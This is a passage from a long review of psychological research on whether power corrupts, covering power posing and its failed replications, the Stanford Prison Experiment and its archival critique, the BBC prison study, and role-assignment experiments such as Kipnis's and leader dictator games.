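An experimenter can pose a person without mentioning power, so body posture seemed to offer a way to avoid the guessing that weakens recall tasks. Many animals spread out to show dominance and shrink to show submission, and people do much the same. In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) asked whether adopting a dominant posture also makes people feel and act powerful.

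### The original experiment

Carney and colleagues told 42 participants that the study was about where to place heart-monitoring electrodes. An experimenter attached the electrodes and moved each participant into two poses, held for one minute each. People in the high-power group took up a lot of space, such as by putting their feet on a desk, while people in the low-power group kept their limbs close to their bodies. Everyone then received $2 and could either keep it or roll a die for an even chance of having $4 or nothing. They also rated how "powerful" and "in charge" they felt, and gave saliva samples before the poses and about 17 minutes after them.

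All four results matched the predictions. In the high-power group, testosterone (a hormone linked to dominance) rose and cortisol (a stress hormone) fell, while the low-power group showed the reverse. Nineteen of the 22 high-power posers (86 per cent) gambled, compared with 12 of the 20 low-power posers (60 per cent). On a four-point scale, feelings of power averaged 2.57 in the high-power group and 1.83 in the low-power group (*d* = 0.9). Carney and colleagues concluded that two short poses could make a person "instantly become more powerful", with possible benefits for job interviews, public speaking and even long-term health. Cuddy's 2012 TED talk on the idea became one of the most watched of all time, according to von Götz and Brohmer's textbook chapter *Power Posing*.

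With about 21 people per group, an observed effect had to be roughly 0.6 or more to reach significance. *The inconsistency of p-curve* (Montoya, Kershaw and Jurgens, 2024) lists the four *p*-values as .045 for testosterone, .009 for cortisol, .049 for gambling and .003 for felt power. If one more low-power poser had gambled, the *p*-value for gambling would have been about .10.

### Larger repeats

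FORRT's *Power Posing*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists one mixed and two failed attempts to repeat the experiment. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) got the mixed result in a study of 200 people. *Embodying Power* (Garrison, Tang and Schmeichel, 2016) reports a preregistered study of 305 people, who held expansive or contractive poses while looking straight ahead or at the ground. The table shows how expansive poses compared with contractive ones.

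| Outcome | Original (42 people) | Ranehill and colleagues (200 people) | Garrison and colleagues (305 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt power | Higher (*d* = 0.9) | Higher (*d* = 0.34) | Lower |
| Gambling | More | No significant difference (*d* = −0.18) | No effect |
| Testosterone | Higher | No significant difference (*d* = −0.20) | Not reported |
| Cortisol | Lower | No significant difference (*d* = −0.16) | Not reported |

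Ranehill and colleagues had more than a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Their estimates for gambling and testosterone were in the opposite direction from the original effects, and the interval for testosterone, about −0.48 to 0.08, is compatible with at most a very small rise. The cortisol result is less decisive, because the data are still compatible with a modest fall. The researchers also found no significant effect on gambling to avoid a loss or on willingness to compete.

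Their procedure differed from the original in several ways. A computer gave the instructions, so the experimenter did not know which pose a participant was holding, and each pose lasted three minutes. The results were much the same among people who found the poses comfortable, which counts against the possibility that discomfort from the longer poses cancelled the benefit. The team also looked at the results from the first 100 people before deciding to recruit another 100. Looking early makes false positives more likely, so it cannot explain the null results, but it makes the finding on felt power (*p* = .017) slightly less secure.

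Later work did not support the hormone claim. A single session of posing had failed to change hormone levels, and Metzler and Grèzes (2019), in *Repeatedly adopting power postures does not affect hormonal correlates of dominance*, found that repeated posing failed too. In *The State of the Science*, Cuddy now accepts that there is not enough evidence for any claim about hormones, and blames unreliable saliva tests, which can give very different readings from the same sample. But noisy measurement makes a real effect harder to detect, so it is no reason to trust a positive result from 42 people over null results from larger groups.

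### Carney's change of mind

According to Fortune (2016), Carney posted a statement on 25 September 2016 saying that she did not believe the effects of power poses were real. Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* preserves the full text, in which she also explains how the original study reached its results. Carney wrote that the data were genuine, but that the sample was "tiny" and many of the effects were "barely there".

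The researchers had tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the gambling result along the way. If a team stops as soon as a result is significant, four such checks roughly double the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive. The researchers had also asked several questions about feeling powerful and reported the ones that "worked". Two tests of the gambling result gave *p*-values of .052 and .05, and they reported the smaller.

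Carney also pointed out a flaw that a faithful replication could have repeated. Participants learned whether they had won the gamble before giving their second saliva sample, and winning can itself raise testosterone. Nineteen high-power posers gambled, compared with 12 low-power posers, so by chance alone nine or ten people would have won in the first group and six in the second. Any rise in testosterone might therefore have come from winning rather than from the pose.

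Cuddy reasonably objects that the statement contained no new data and dismissed the effect on felt power along with the other effects. In 2017, Carney co-wrote a paper acknowledging that a pooled analysis of preregistered studies had found a reliable effect on felt power. But the admissions about the methods used in 2010 still stand, and they concern felt power as well as gambling.

### The argument over published *p*-values

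In 2015, Carney, Cuddy and Yap answered Ranehill and colleagues by reviewing 33 studies that they counted as successes. In *Power Posing: P-Curving the Evidence*, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) tested whether those studies contained any evidence. Their method, *p*-curve, uses only significant results and examines how their *p*-values are spread between 0 and .05. If there is no real effect, as many should fall between .04 and .05 as below .01. For a moderate effect, Montoya and colleagues put the ratio at about six results below .01 for each one between .04 and .05.

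Simmons and Simonsohn found no such excess of low values. Cuddy, Schultz and Fosse (2018) then added 20 studies and concluded that the literature did contain evidence of real effects. Each team also estimated the average statistical power of the studies, as did Schimmack and Brunner in a separate analysis. McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2020), in *Average Power*, compare the three estimates.

| Analysis | Studies | Average statistical power | 95% interval |
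|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Simonsohn | 33 | 5% | 5% to 18% |
| Cuddy, Schultz and Fosse | 53 | 44% | 20% to 66% |
| Schimmack and Brunner | 53 | 29% | 11% to 53% |

An estimate of 5 per cent is what we would expect if every effect were zero. It also has the narrowest interval, although it rests on the fewest studies. McShane and colleagues show that this is because the method gives narrow intervals whenever the estimate is very low, whatever the true value. Even under ideal conditions, when they simulated 30 significant studies that each had statistical power of about 50 per cent, the estimates typically ranged from 24 to 70 per cent. They conclude that such estimates are too imprecise to be useful, so we cannot settle the dispute with the numbers in the table.

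The choice of *p*-values also matters, because many studies report several and *p*-curve uses only one from each. Montoya and colleagues reran the analyses with every possible combination. For the Simmons and Simonsohn studies, about 25 per cent of the 2,592 combinations indicated real effects, while the rest were inconclusive or indicated too little statistical power. For the larger set, all 59.7 million combinations indicated real effects.

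How far that result supports Cuddy's side depends on which studies were included. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2017), in *Outliers*, examined the four with the smallest *p*-values. In one, physical therapists pushed down on a colleague's arm, and the colleague resisted better when standing straight than when slouching. The study's researchers attributed the difference to body mechanics. Another study treated repeated answers from 15 students, all posing together in a classroom, as if they were independent. Montoya and colleagues got nearly identical results without the four outliers, so these studies alone do not explain the disagreement. But a positive *p*-curve means only that at least one study in the set found a real effect. A set that includes studies of slouching and mood could produce one even if posture had no effect on behaviour.

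The two sides agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Simmons and Simonsohn left felt power out of their main analysis, but reported separately that these results did seem to contain evidence of an effect. Cuddy and colleagues found good evidence for effects on felt power and emotion, but not for effects on hormones or behaviour. Neither analysis supported the claim that posing changes behaviour.

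### Pooling the results

Körner, Röseler and colleagues (2022), in *Dominance and prestige*, carried out a preregistered meta-analysis of 88 studies with 9,779 participants. It covered both power poses and upright versus slumped postures, and the overall effect was *g* = 0.35, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.42. The results varied by type of outcome:

- Self-reports, such as feeling powerful or confident, showed an effect.
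- Behaviour also showed an effect, but publication bias or a few extreme results may have inflated it.
- Hormones and other bodily measures showed no reliable effect.

Körner and Schütz write in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the effect on behaviour almost disappeared once they allowed for publication bias.

Even the self-reports may partly reflect demand effects. Körner and colleagues found larger effects in studies that had no cover story, and in those where the same person tried both kinds of posture and could easily guess the purpose. Lakens (2026), in *Evaluating Dr. Cuddy's Claim that the Debunking of Power Posing is a Myth*, describes an experiment on 108 German schoolchildren. After posing for a minute, children in the high-power group were more likely to choose a picture showing a good relationship with their teacher. Lakens argues that only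 a demand effect could explain this, because a minute of posing cannot change a relationship formed over months. This slightly overstates the case, since a child in a better mood might also choose a more cheerful picture. Still, the result shows that answers to a questionnaire can easily change when the relationship they describe has not.

The effect of expansive posture on felt power is probably real but small. Lakens puts the pooled effect on self-reports at 0.37. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect of that size takes about 117 people per group, and the 2010 study had about 21.

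### Standing tall or not slouching

Most posture studies, like most recall studies, had no neutral group. Credé (2019), in *A Negative Effect of a Contractive Pose is not Evidence*, looked at the 11 significant results on felt power that Cuddy and colleagues had analysed. Only one came from a study with a neutral posture. In that study, people felt most dominant when sitting normally (5.52), slightly less so when slouching (5.17) and least when sitting in the expansive posture (4.24). Similarly, in studies of mood, contractive poses made people feel worse and expansive poses had little or no effect.

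Cuddy acknowledges that another large meta-analysis found much the same pattern and calls it "a refinement". That understates its importance for anyone who wants to use power posing before an interview, because the advice assumes that an expansive pose is better than standing normally. Like the restaurant experiment, these studies may show more about feeling powerless than about feeling powerful.

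In a later experiment, reported in *Power pose effects on approach and avoidance decisions*, Metzler, Vilarem and colleagues (2023) tested 79 men before and after posing. The men saw pictures of a waiting room and chose a seat near to or far from someone with an angry or frightened face. Contracted poses made them more likely to avoid the angry person, while expansive poses changed little. Only two participants suspected a link between the poses and the task, so demand effects are an unlikely explanation. But the key result was a three-way interaction with a *p*-value of .029, and Metzler and colleagues say it needs replicating.

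### The newest studies

Cuddy argues, including in a LinkedIn post, that research since 2016 has vindicated power posing, including its effects on behaviour. Lakens checked the studies cited in the post and found that several do not support her claim. Barel and colleagues (2024), whom Cuddy credits with a partial effect on risk-taking, found no difference in risk-taking between high-power and low-power posers. A 2025 study of brain activity did find a difference, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Lakens also could not find one of the cited papers in any literature database.

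Preregistration makes it easier to judge the more promising results. In *Using bodily displays to facilitating approach action outcomes*, Elkjær, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2022) studied how posture affects people's readiness to pursue a personal goal. According to Lakens, they had predicted that the expansive group would do better than both the contractive and neutral groups, but it did not differ from the neutral group. The comparison between the expansive and contractive poses was also confounded, because participants nodded their heads during the expansive pose and shook them during the contractive one.

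A report from September 2026 is more favourable to the idea that posture affects behaviour. Dolan (2026), in *Desk setups that encourage an expansive posture may boost risk-taking*, describes a study that used features such as a high desk to make people sit upright without realising their posture was being manipulated. They took more risks and felt more pride. Gueta (2026), in *Sit up straight*, describes similar findings, possibly from the same study, and adds that upright participants earned more than slouched ones. Hiding the manipulation is an improvement because it makes demand effects less likely. But Körner and colleagues count nine earlier experiments that failed to reproduce the original gambling result, so the new result needs an independent repeat before it can outweigh them.

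### From feeling powerful to treating people badly

Participants in Ranehill and colleagues' study felt more powerful after expansive poses but did not gamble or compete more. PsyPost reports that in a study by the psychologist Joseph Cesario and colleagues, posing also made people feel more powerful but showed no sign of a practical benefit. Feeling more powerful is therefore not evidence of behaving differently, so researchers who want to know whether power makes people exploit others have to measure exploitation.

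Posture researchers rarely measured corrupt behaviour. Most of their behavioural measures concerned risk, competition, persistence or creativity, and a person can take more risks without treating anyone worse. One exception is a 2013 paper by Yap and colleagues, including Carney and Cuddy, that linked expansive posture to stealing, cheating and traffic violations. Of the posture studies, it bears most directly on the claim that power corrupts, but it came from the same research group as the 2010 experiment, so it needs a large independent replication before it can count as strong evidence.

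Prosocial behaviour received even less attention. Garrison and colleagues included an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People who had looked straight ahead were more likely to reject a low offer than people who had looked at the ground. However, the money was imaginary, and people may reject a low offer to punish unfairness as well as out of hostility. Metzler and colleagues had speculated that contracted poses might draw people towards a frightened stranger, who could need help. Their participants showed no clear preference for sitting near or far from one, and choosing a seat in a picture is very different from helping someone.

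## The Stanford Prison Experiment and later prison simulations

The Stanford Prison Experiment of August 1971 gave participants far more opportunity to mistreat others than the experiments on memory and posture did. Young men acting as guards disrupted the prisoners' sleep, restricted their food and humiliated them. The study became the standard evidence that ordinary people turn cruel when they get power, and most introductory psychology textbooks still describe it.

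### Six days in a basement

Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, placed a newspaper advertisement for male college students to join a study of prison life at $15 a day. *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, 1973) reports that the researchers interviewed and tested a large group of volunteers, picked a "normal" sample and randomly made half of them guards. According to Simply Psychology's *Stanford Prison Experiment*, the team chose 24 men, but two stayed in reserve and one dropped out, leaving ten prisoners and eleven guards. The guards worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and then went home. The prisoners stayed day and night in the mock prison, which was in the basement of the psychology department.

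Zimbardo acted as prison superintendent and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as warden. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards they could not hit anyone but could create boredom, "a sense of fear to some degree" and a feeling of powerlessness. The guards had uniforms, mirrored sunglasses and wooden batons. Local police "arrested" the prisoners at home and drove them blindfolded to the basement, where they changed into numbered smocks and stocking caps.

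Zimbardo describes the events in a 2018 reply to critics, *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*. On the first day, the guards giggled as they gave orders. On the second, the prisoners rebelled, and all nine working guards helped put down the rebellion. After that, several guards became much harsher. They ordered long sets of push-ups, withheld food, made up arbitrary rules and had prisoners use buckets at night instead of toilets. On the fifth night, a shift led by a guard nicknamed "John Wayne" made prisoners mime sex with one another. By then, five prisoners had left early for what Zimbardo calls extreme emotional or medical reasons. That evening, Christina Maslach, a psychologist who was dating Zimbardo, saw guards tormenting hooded, chained prisoners and angrily objected. Zimbardo stopped the study the next morning, on the sixth of a planned fourteen days.

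Haney and colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and using the power that came with it. They thought their result went further than Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments because no authority figure was giving the guards orders. This is a very strong form of the change account, in which the role alone makes normal people cruel.

### Why one prison could not isolate the role

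If the study had run exactly as its published reports describe, random assignment would have ruled out the possibility that cruel men had chosen to be guards.

But random assignment gave every guard a uniform, a baton, a briefing, two colleagues, a superintendent who approved of firmness and, from the second day, prisoners in revolt. Because every guard got all of these, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Comparing guards with prisoners does not help, because the prisoners had no one under them to mistreat.

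To isolate the effect of the guard role, researchers would need to run several simulated prisons that differed in only one respect, such as whether they briefed the guards. Guards on the same shift copy and encourage one another, so eleven guards in one prison are closer to one observation than to eleven. The number of prisons would therefore matter more than the number of guards.

An Australian team, Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams (1979), came nearer to this design by comparing three regimes in mock prisons. They told guards to be authoritarian, democratic or participatory. According to Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019), in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, only the authoritarian instructions led to hostility like that at Stanford. Zimbardo cites the experiment as support, because the Australians concluded that hostility in prisons comes mainly from the regime and not from the personalities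 of the people inside. The experiment does suggest that the situation matters more than personality. But since all three regimes had guards and only one led to such hostility, it also weakens the idea that the guard's role is enough to cause it.

### What the archive contained

Zimbardo deposited the study's records in Stanford's archives. Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, worked through them and interviewed about half of the participants by phone. Le Texier reported the findings in a French book in 2018 and in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). The findings contradict the study's published account on several points.

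The guards had far more training than Zimbardo had reported. After Zimbardo's briefing, Jaffe spent five or six hours with them. In the part that survives on tape, he told them to order prisoners around and never make requests, use a "firm policemanlike voice" and devise rewards and punishments. When a guard worried about where "some of these sadisms" might lead, Jaffe pointed out that the team had access to a health centre.

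This coaching continued after the prisoners arrived. One guard wrote afterwards that Jaffe or Zimbardo had told the guards to take a hard attitude on Wednesday because they had been lenient on Tuesday. Another praised Jaffe's "very good sado-creative ideas", which included blowing whistles outside the cells in the middle of the night.

The guards did not invent the prison's rules either, although Zimbardo had said they did. A few months earlier, Jaffe and two classmates had staged a mock prison in their dormitory as coursework for Zimbardo's seminar. Eleven of the 17 rules in Zimbardo's prison were copies of Jaffe's, and the other six were mostly adaptations of them. According to the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's Retraction Watch article *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*, Zimbardo left the dormitory study out of his accounts for decades.

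The guards also knew what the researchers hoped to see. The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2018) reports that Zimbardo told them on orientation day that his grant was for studying what leads to mob behaviour and violence. Some guards saw themselves as assistants in a study of the prisoners. One said at the debriefing that the guards were "kind of like the employees", and another pulled out after the orientation because he expected "too much harassment". These are ideal conditions for a demand effect. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* reports that Jared Bartels recently showed the briefing text to new participants, who inferred that Zimbardo expected guards to be hostile.

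The prisoners' confinement was partly real. When several asked to leave, the researchers told them they would have to apply to a parole board. Only a medical or psychiatric emergency would get them out, which gave them a reason to act as if they were having one. Perry (2025), in *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, writes that Le Texier counted three releases for emotional distress, compared with Zimbardo's five, and that at least one prisoner had faked his distress. The most famous breakdown is hard to classify as real or faked. The prisoner told researchers in 1971 that acting "mad, or upset" had seemed the easiest way out, but also that he really had been upset while manipulating them.

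Le Texier also disputes why the experiment ended early. In his account, the guards were losing control of the remaining prisoners by the sixth day, and a visiting lawyer had questioned whether the team could legally hold volunteers against their will. Maslach's objection may still have been the deciding factor. But if the guards were losing control, the story that their power kept growing until an outsider stopped it is wrong.

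The best-known item in the archive is an 18-minute recording of Jaffe talking to John Mark, a guard who had been hanging back. Jaffe tells Mark that "every guard is going to be what we call a tough guard". Mark answers that he is not very tough and would let things cool off if it were up to him. Jaffe keeps pressing, saying that the whole experiment depends on how the guards behave, but Mark never agrees. Recordings cover less than a tenth of the study, so we can't tell how many other guards had a similar talk.

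The team may also have removed a guard for not playing his role. James Peterson told The Stanford Daily that he was a silly, awkward guard and that, after one shift, someone on the team told him he did not need to come back. Zimbardo did not remember Peterson, but said the only reason to let a guard go would be "if he was not playing his role". If the team did remove Peterson for that reason, the guards who stayed are poor evidence of how people behave when they become guards.

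### Zimbardo's reply

In the 2018 statement, Zimbardo argues that the team asked guards to be firm and active but never brutal, that it banned physical force, and that real wardens put much more pressure on their staff. The last point is probably true, but it changes the claim. If guards need pressure from above before they turn harsh, the uniform alone does not make them harsh. Zimbardo also writes that the guards had no "formal or detailed instructions", which is hard to reconcile with Jaffe's long session. The ban on force did not hold, since Retraction Watch describes guards hitting prisoners with a baton and spraying them with a fire extinguisher.

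Zimbardo's argument about timing is better. None of the guards was domineering during the first two shifts, despite Jaffe's request, and the harshness began only after the prisoners rebelled. If coaching had been enough, the guards should have become harsh sooner, so the rebellion probably contributed. However, guards may react more harshly to a rebellion if they believe that the experiment will fail unless they keep control.

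The statement also points to differences among the guards. One or two on each shift grew steadily meaner, while others stayed even-tempered or kind. Zimbardo takes this as proof that the cruel guards acted on their own initiative rather than simply meeting the researchers' expectations. But people respond differently to the same hint, so variety among the guards is weak evidence against a demand effect. It is a bigger problem for the original conclusion, because if the uniform naturally produced aggression, there should have been no kind guards.

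David Eshelman, the guard nicknamed "John Wayne", said he had based his character on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*. Zimbardo objects that the sexual humiliation went far beyond play-acting. He is right that the harm was real, since the prisoners did the push-ups and lost sleep. But Eshelman's motives matter to the question of what power does to people. Someone who acts the villain because he thinks a researcher wants one may behave quite differently as a real supervisor.

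Zimbardo does admit one major flaw, that he became absorbed in his role as superintendent. By the fifth day, he writes, the prisoners' miserable toilet run was just "a checkmark on my daily schedule". Carlo Prescott, a former convict who led the mock parole board, abused the prisoners who came before him until some cried, and later said he felt sick at what he had become. These two cases are arguably closer to corruption by power than the guards' behaviour, because there is no sign that anyone coached either man. But they are anecdotes, and Zimbardo's desire for his study to succeed could explain his indifference equally well. That explanation would fit Guinote's view that power makes people pursue the goals of their role more intently.

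Zimbardo later retreated from his strongest claim, made to the New York Times in 1971, that almost anyone could be made to act brutally in the right situation. In 2018 he told The Stanford Daily that such statements had been exaggerated, "probably even from me", and presented the study as a warning about what might happen. That September, he and Haney signed a joint statement with two of their main critics, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018). It described the Stanford study and the critics' own prison study as "one-trial demonstration studies" and said the signatories had no definitive evidence that any of them had committed fraud. Le Texier did not sign. After Zimbardo and Haney published a further defence, Le Texier (2020) replied with *The SPE Remains Debunked*, which the journal *American Psychologist* rejected for adding too little and for its tone.

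### The question of retraction

Brannigan raised the question of retraction after Zimbardo died in October 2024. He thinks retraction would be desirable but is no longer possible, because the journal that published the main paper in 1973 closed in 1978. It would also come too late, since newspapers had spread the story well before any academic journal printed it. He hopes instead for more careful textbooks.

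Readers of the article disagreed about whether retraction was a good idea even in principle. One wanted it so that students who look up the paper would see at once that it is unreliable. Another replied that a flawed classic needs a signed, detailed explanation of what went wrong, not just a bare notice from an editor. This reader cited Gregor Mendel's work on heredity as an example. The statistician Ronald Fisher said in the 1930s that Mendel's data were too good to be true, and later researchers have questioned Fisher's analysis.

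Le Texier and the journalist Ben Blum want the study removed from textbooks. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, the two critics who signed the joint statement, would keep it. In *Doing ill for 'the greater good'*, published in In-Mind, they and their colleagues argue that some guards did behave cruelly and that the archive now helps to explain why. Keeping the study seems better, provided that textbooks also cover the archival evidence. The claim that the guards had no training is false, but a student who read only the 1973 paper would not learn that.

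### Harshness for a worthy cause

Haslam and colleagues offer a different explanation of the cruelty, which they call identity leadership. On this view, people rarely become cruel just because they occupy a role. They become cruel when a leader persuades them that they and the leader belong to the same group, that the group's cause is noble, and that the cause requires treating others harshly.

The tape of Jaffe and Mark contains all three elements. Jaffe presents the guards and researchers as a team and says that the experiment will fall apart if the guards do. He then explains that the purpose is to show the public what prisons are like and to win reform. "We're not trying to do this just because we're sadists", he says. So he was asking Mark to be harsh for a week to reduce cruelty in real prisons. At least one guard seems to have accepted this reasoning, and wrote that acting like a guard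 was "part of finding out how people react to real oppression".

Some of the evidence is less convincing. Haslam and colleagues count 57 uses of "we", "us" and "our" in the meeting, or one every 30 words, compared with one every 79 words in the speeches of winning candidates in Australian elections. But Jaffe's "we" often means only the research team, as when he opens by telling Mark, "We noticed this morning that you weren't really lending a hand". Mark also refused to toughen up, so the best-documented attempt at identity leadership failed with the person it was aimed at. And the guard who compared himself to an employee may have been doing what he thought he was paid to do, not acting out of devotion to prison reform.

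Haslam and colleagues accept that the archive cannot establish what caused the cruelty. The study was small and had no controls, so the same guards might have been cruel anyway. The archive does establish that the researchers tried to make the guards harsh and that several guards knew it. That is enough to reject the claim that the role produced the cruelty on its own, but it does not confirm that identity leadership explains it.

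### The BBC prison study

In 2001, Haslam and Reicher built a mock prison for a study that the BBC filmed that year and broadcast in 2002. Reicher and Haslam (2006) published the results. They grouped the men by traits linked to authoritarianism, then randomly assigned five to be guards and ten to be prisoners, as FORRT's *Stanford Prison Experiment* describes. They forbade violence and asked the guards to keep the prison running, but did not tell them how to behave.

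These guards were reluctant to impose discipline and did not become tyrants. The prisoners overcame them, and the system collapsed. A regime like Stanford's seemed possible only later, when a participant who promised to restore order won support among a new set of guards.

Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. The participants had answered a national advertisement for a televised experiment, and they wore microphones at all times. The researchers also intervened often, gave daily psychological tests and let prisoners compete to become guards. Philip Bimpson, who led the prisoners' revolt, told Zimbardo that the prisoners won because they organised faster than the guards, which would explain the outcome without a general theory of power.

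The television cameras are a serious limitation, as Zimbardo objected. A guard who expects his family to watch has a strong reason not to bully anyone, so we can't infer from the study how he would behave in private. But Zimbardo's objection also implies that the role is not enough to make a guard a tyrant, since an audience can prevent it. The researchers were watching the Stanford guards too, and some guards took their silence as permission. One recalled thinking about Zimbardo, "He's not stopping me." The guards in both prisons may have behaved as they thought the people watching wanted.

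Haslam and Reicher agreed in the joint statement that their study was not a direct replication. It also used a single prison with no comparison group, so it can't show why its guards failed. Still, one prison in which guards do not turn cruel is enough to refute the claim that they always do, though no single prison could prove that claim.

### Who volunteers for a prison study

Random assignment made the Stanford guards and prisoners similar to each other, but not necessarily to other students, because all of them had answered an advertisement about prison life. In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, Carnahan and McFarland (2007) tested whether such an advertisement attracts unusual people. They recruited students with two versions, one almost identical to the 1971 text and one without the words "of prison life".

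The students who volunteered for the prison study scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. They scored lower on empathy and altruism. Carnahan and McFarland suggest that such people, once together, might have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse", in a passage quoted by The Psychologist. That would combine two of the four explanations, since selection would bring the men together and disinhibition would then lead to abuse.

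Haney and Zimbardo published a critique in 2009. McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that they appreciated the Stanford study, but that it took too little account of how people choose situations and are chosen for them.

Carnahan and McFarland's experiment has important limits. It measured personality but never put anyone in a prison, so it did not show that these volunteers would have abused power. The Stanford team had also screened its applicants, which may have removed the most extreme. And a student who volunteered for a study of prison life in 2007 may have had a better idea of what it would involve than one in 1971, because the Stanford study was by then famous and photographs of American guards abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had appeared three years earlier. In 1971, according to Zimbardo,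 none of the participants even wanted to be a guard. Self-selection is still a plausible contributor to the cruelty at Stanford, and a problem for any claim that the guards were typical young men.

### Milgram and the need for followers

Milgram's experiments of the 1960s tested obedience. An experimenter told members of the public to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks, which were in fact fake, and many continued to the end. Burger (2009) partly replicated the procedure, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that most people were still willing to go on. The participants controlled what happened to the stranger but acted under instruction, so these experiments reveal more about followers than about people who hold power in their own right.

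Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science, whereas the usual lesson is that people obey authority blindly. Haslam and colleagues cite in support later studies in which people were more willing to go on when they identified more with the researcher, and when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the experiment instead of giving a direct order. This is better evidence for identity leadership than anything from Stanford, since Milgram's studies had larger samples and more careful controls. The Conversation's *Rethinking long held beliefs about the psychology of evil* summarises the theory as "motivated leadership and engaged followership".

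Whether or not identification is the right explanation, the studies all indicate that a person who wants to mistreat people on any scale needs others to carry it out. Zimbardo could not run a harsh prison alone, and Jaffe had to spend hours preparing the guards and then argue with one who would not join in. Milgram's experimenter relied on participants to operate the shock machine. The BBC guards had formal authority but would not use it together, and their regime fell.

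However, abuse does not require every guard to take part willingly. A few enthusiastic guards were enough at Stanford because the rest let them carry on. Zimbardo notes that none of the kind guards stepped in to stop the cruel ones. Mark, who treated prisoners decently, recalled that his refusal to be tough left him badly placed to challenge the other guards, and most of the abuse took place on a shift he did not work.

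## Experiments that give people real control over others

The Stanford guards had real control over their prisoners, but they also had uniforms, a briefing and a superintendent who wanted them to be tough. Other researchers have given people control over something smaller, such as a stranger's pay, and changed one feature of the situation at a time. In this method, called role assignment, researchers assign power at random, so the results can't be explained by the kind of people who tend to gain power. Unlike in a recall task, participants' decisions can also affect someone else.

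### Supervisors with and without formal powers

Kipnis (1972) ran the best-known early experiment of this kind and published it as *Does Power Corrupt?* Twenty-eight business students supervised workers in a simulated company. Half could only try to persuade the workers. The other half also had formal powers, such as transferring workers and raising or cutting their pay.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, summarises Kipnis's results. Supervisors with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and used persuasion alone in 16 per cent of them. They rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did, and the more often they had tried to influence the workers, the less they valued them. They also tended to attribute the workers' effort to outside causes such as pay, whereas supervisors without formal powers were almost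 three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker over a coffee or a Coke, 35 per cent of the supervisors with formal powers said yes, compared with 79 per cent of the others.

These findings suggest how power could change a person step by step. Supervisors who can reward and punish workers do so, conclude that the workers try only because of the rewards, and come to respect them less. But each step also has a more innocent explanation. Supervisors given a list of powers may assume that the researcher wants them to use those powers. A supervisor who has just raised a worker's pay has good reason to think that pay affected the worker's effort, and one who has cut it may feel awkward about having coffee with the worker. Giving raises was also part of the job, so using formal powers was not in itself corrupt.

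The experiment was also small. With 14 students in each group, the percentages for coffee correspond to 5 and 11 students, and the *p*-value is about .02 or .05 depending on the test. MacLellan looked for a replication and asked several specialists, none of whom knew of a published one. MacLellan's own pilot study had seven participants, too few to count for or against Kipnis. Untested findings in psychology replicate only about half the time, and those from small studies less often, so Kipnis's results are little more than an interesting hypothesis.

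### Leaders who set other people's pay

Sturm and Antonakis complained that researchers had neglected situations in which people with real power can gain at the expense of the common good. Antonakis had already helped run an experiment on such a situation. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the others have no say. They randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders and gave each leader one or three followers. Some leaders could choose from the first three divisions in the table below, and others from all four. Each leader made one anonymous choice, and every 100 points were worth $5.60.

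| Leader's choice | Points for leader | Points for a single follower | Points for each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders saw only numbered options, without labels such as "selfish". If a leader with one follower chooses the selfish option instead of the default, the leader gains 50 points ($2.80) and the follower loses 60 ($3.36), which reduces their combined total from 410 points to 400. If there are three followers, they each lose 20 points ($1.12), again 60 in total. The very selfish option triples these amounts, so the leader gains 150 points ($8.40) and the followers lose 180. In every case, the followers together lose six points for every five the leader gains.

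Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later used the same game with business students at another European university. They analysed the choices of 149 leaders, who answered a questionnaire about moral dilemmas after learning their role and before dividing the points. The table shows the share of leaders in each study who picked either of the selfish options. The figures from Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from a statistical model.

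| Followers and options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the first study, extra followers and an extra option each made leaders more selfish. In the second, only the extra option did. Leaders with three followers gave principles such as justice about half a standard deviation less weight in the moral questionnaire, but they did not take noticeably more money.

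The effect of the extra option is the more reliable of the two, but it is less secure than it looks in the table. Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When they included these leaders, the effect was no longer significant. The researchers suggest that leaders may be less willing to be selfish when they can work out who their followers are.

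### More power or more temptation

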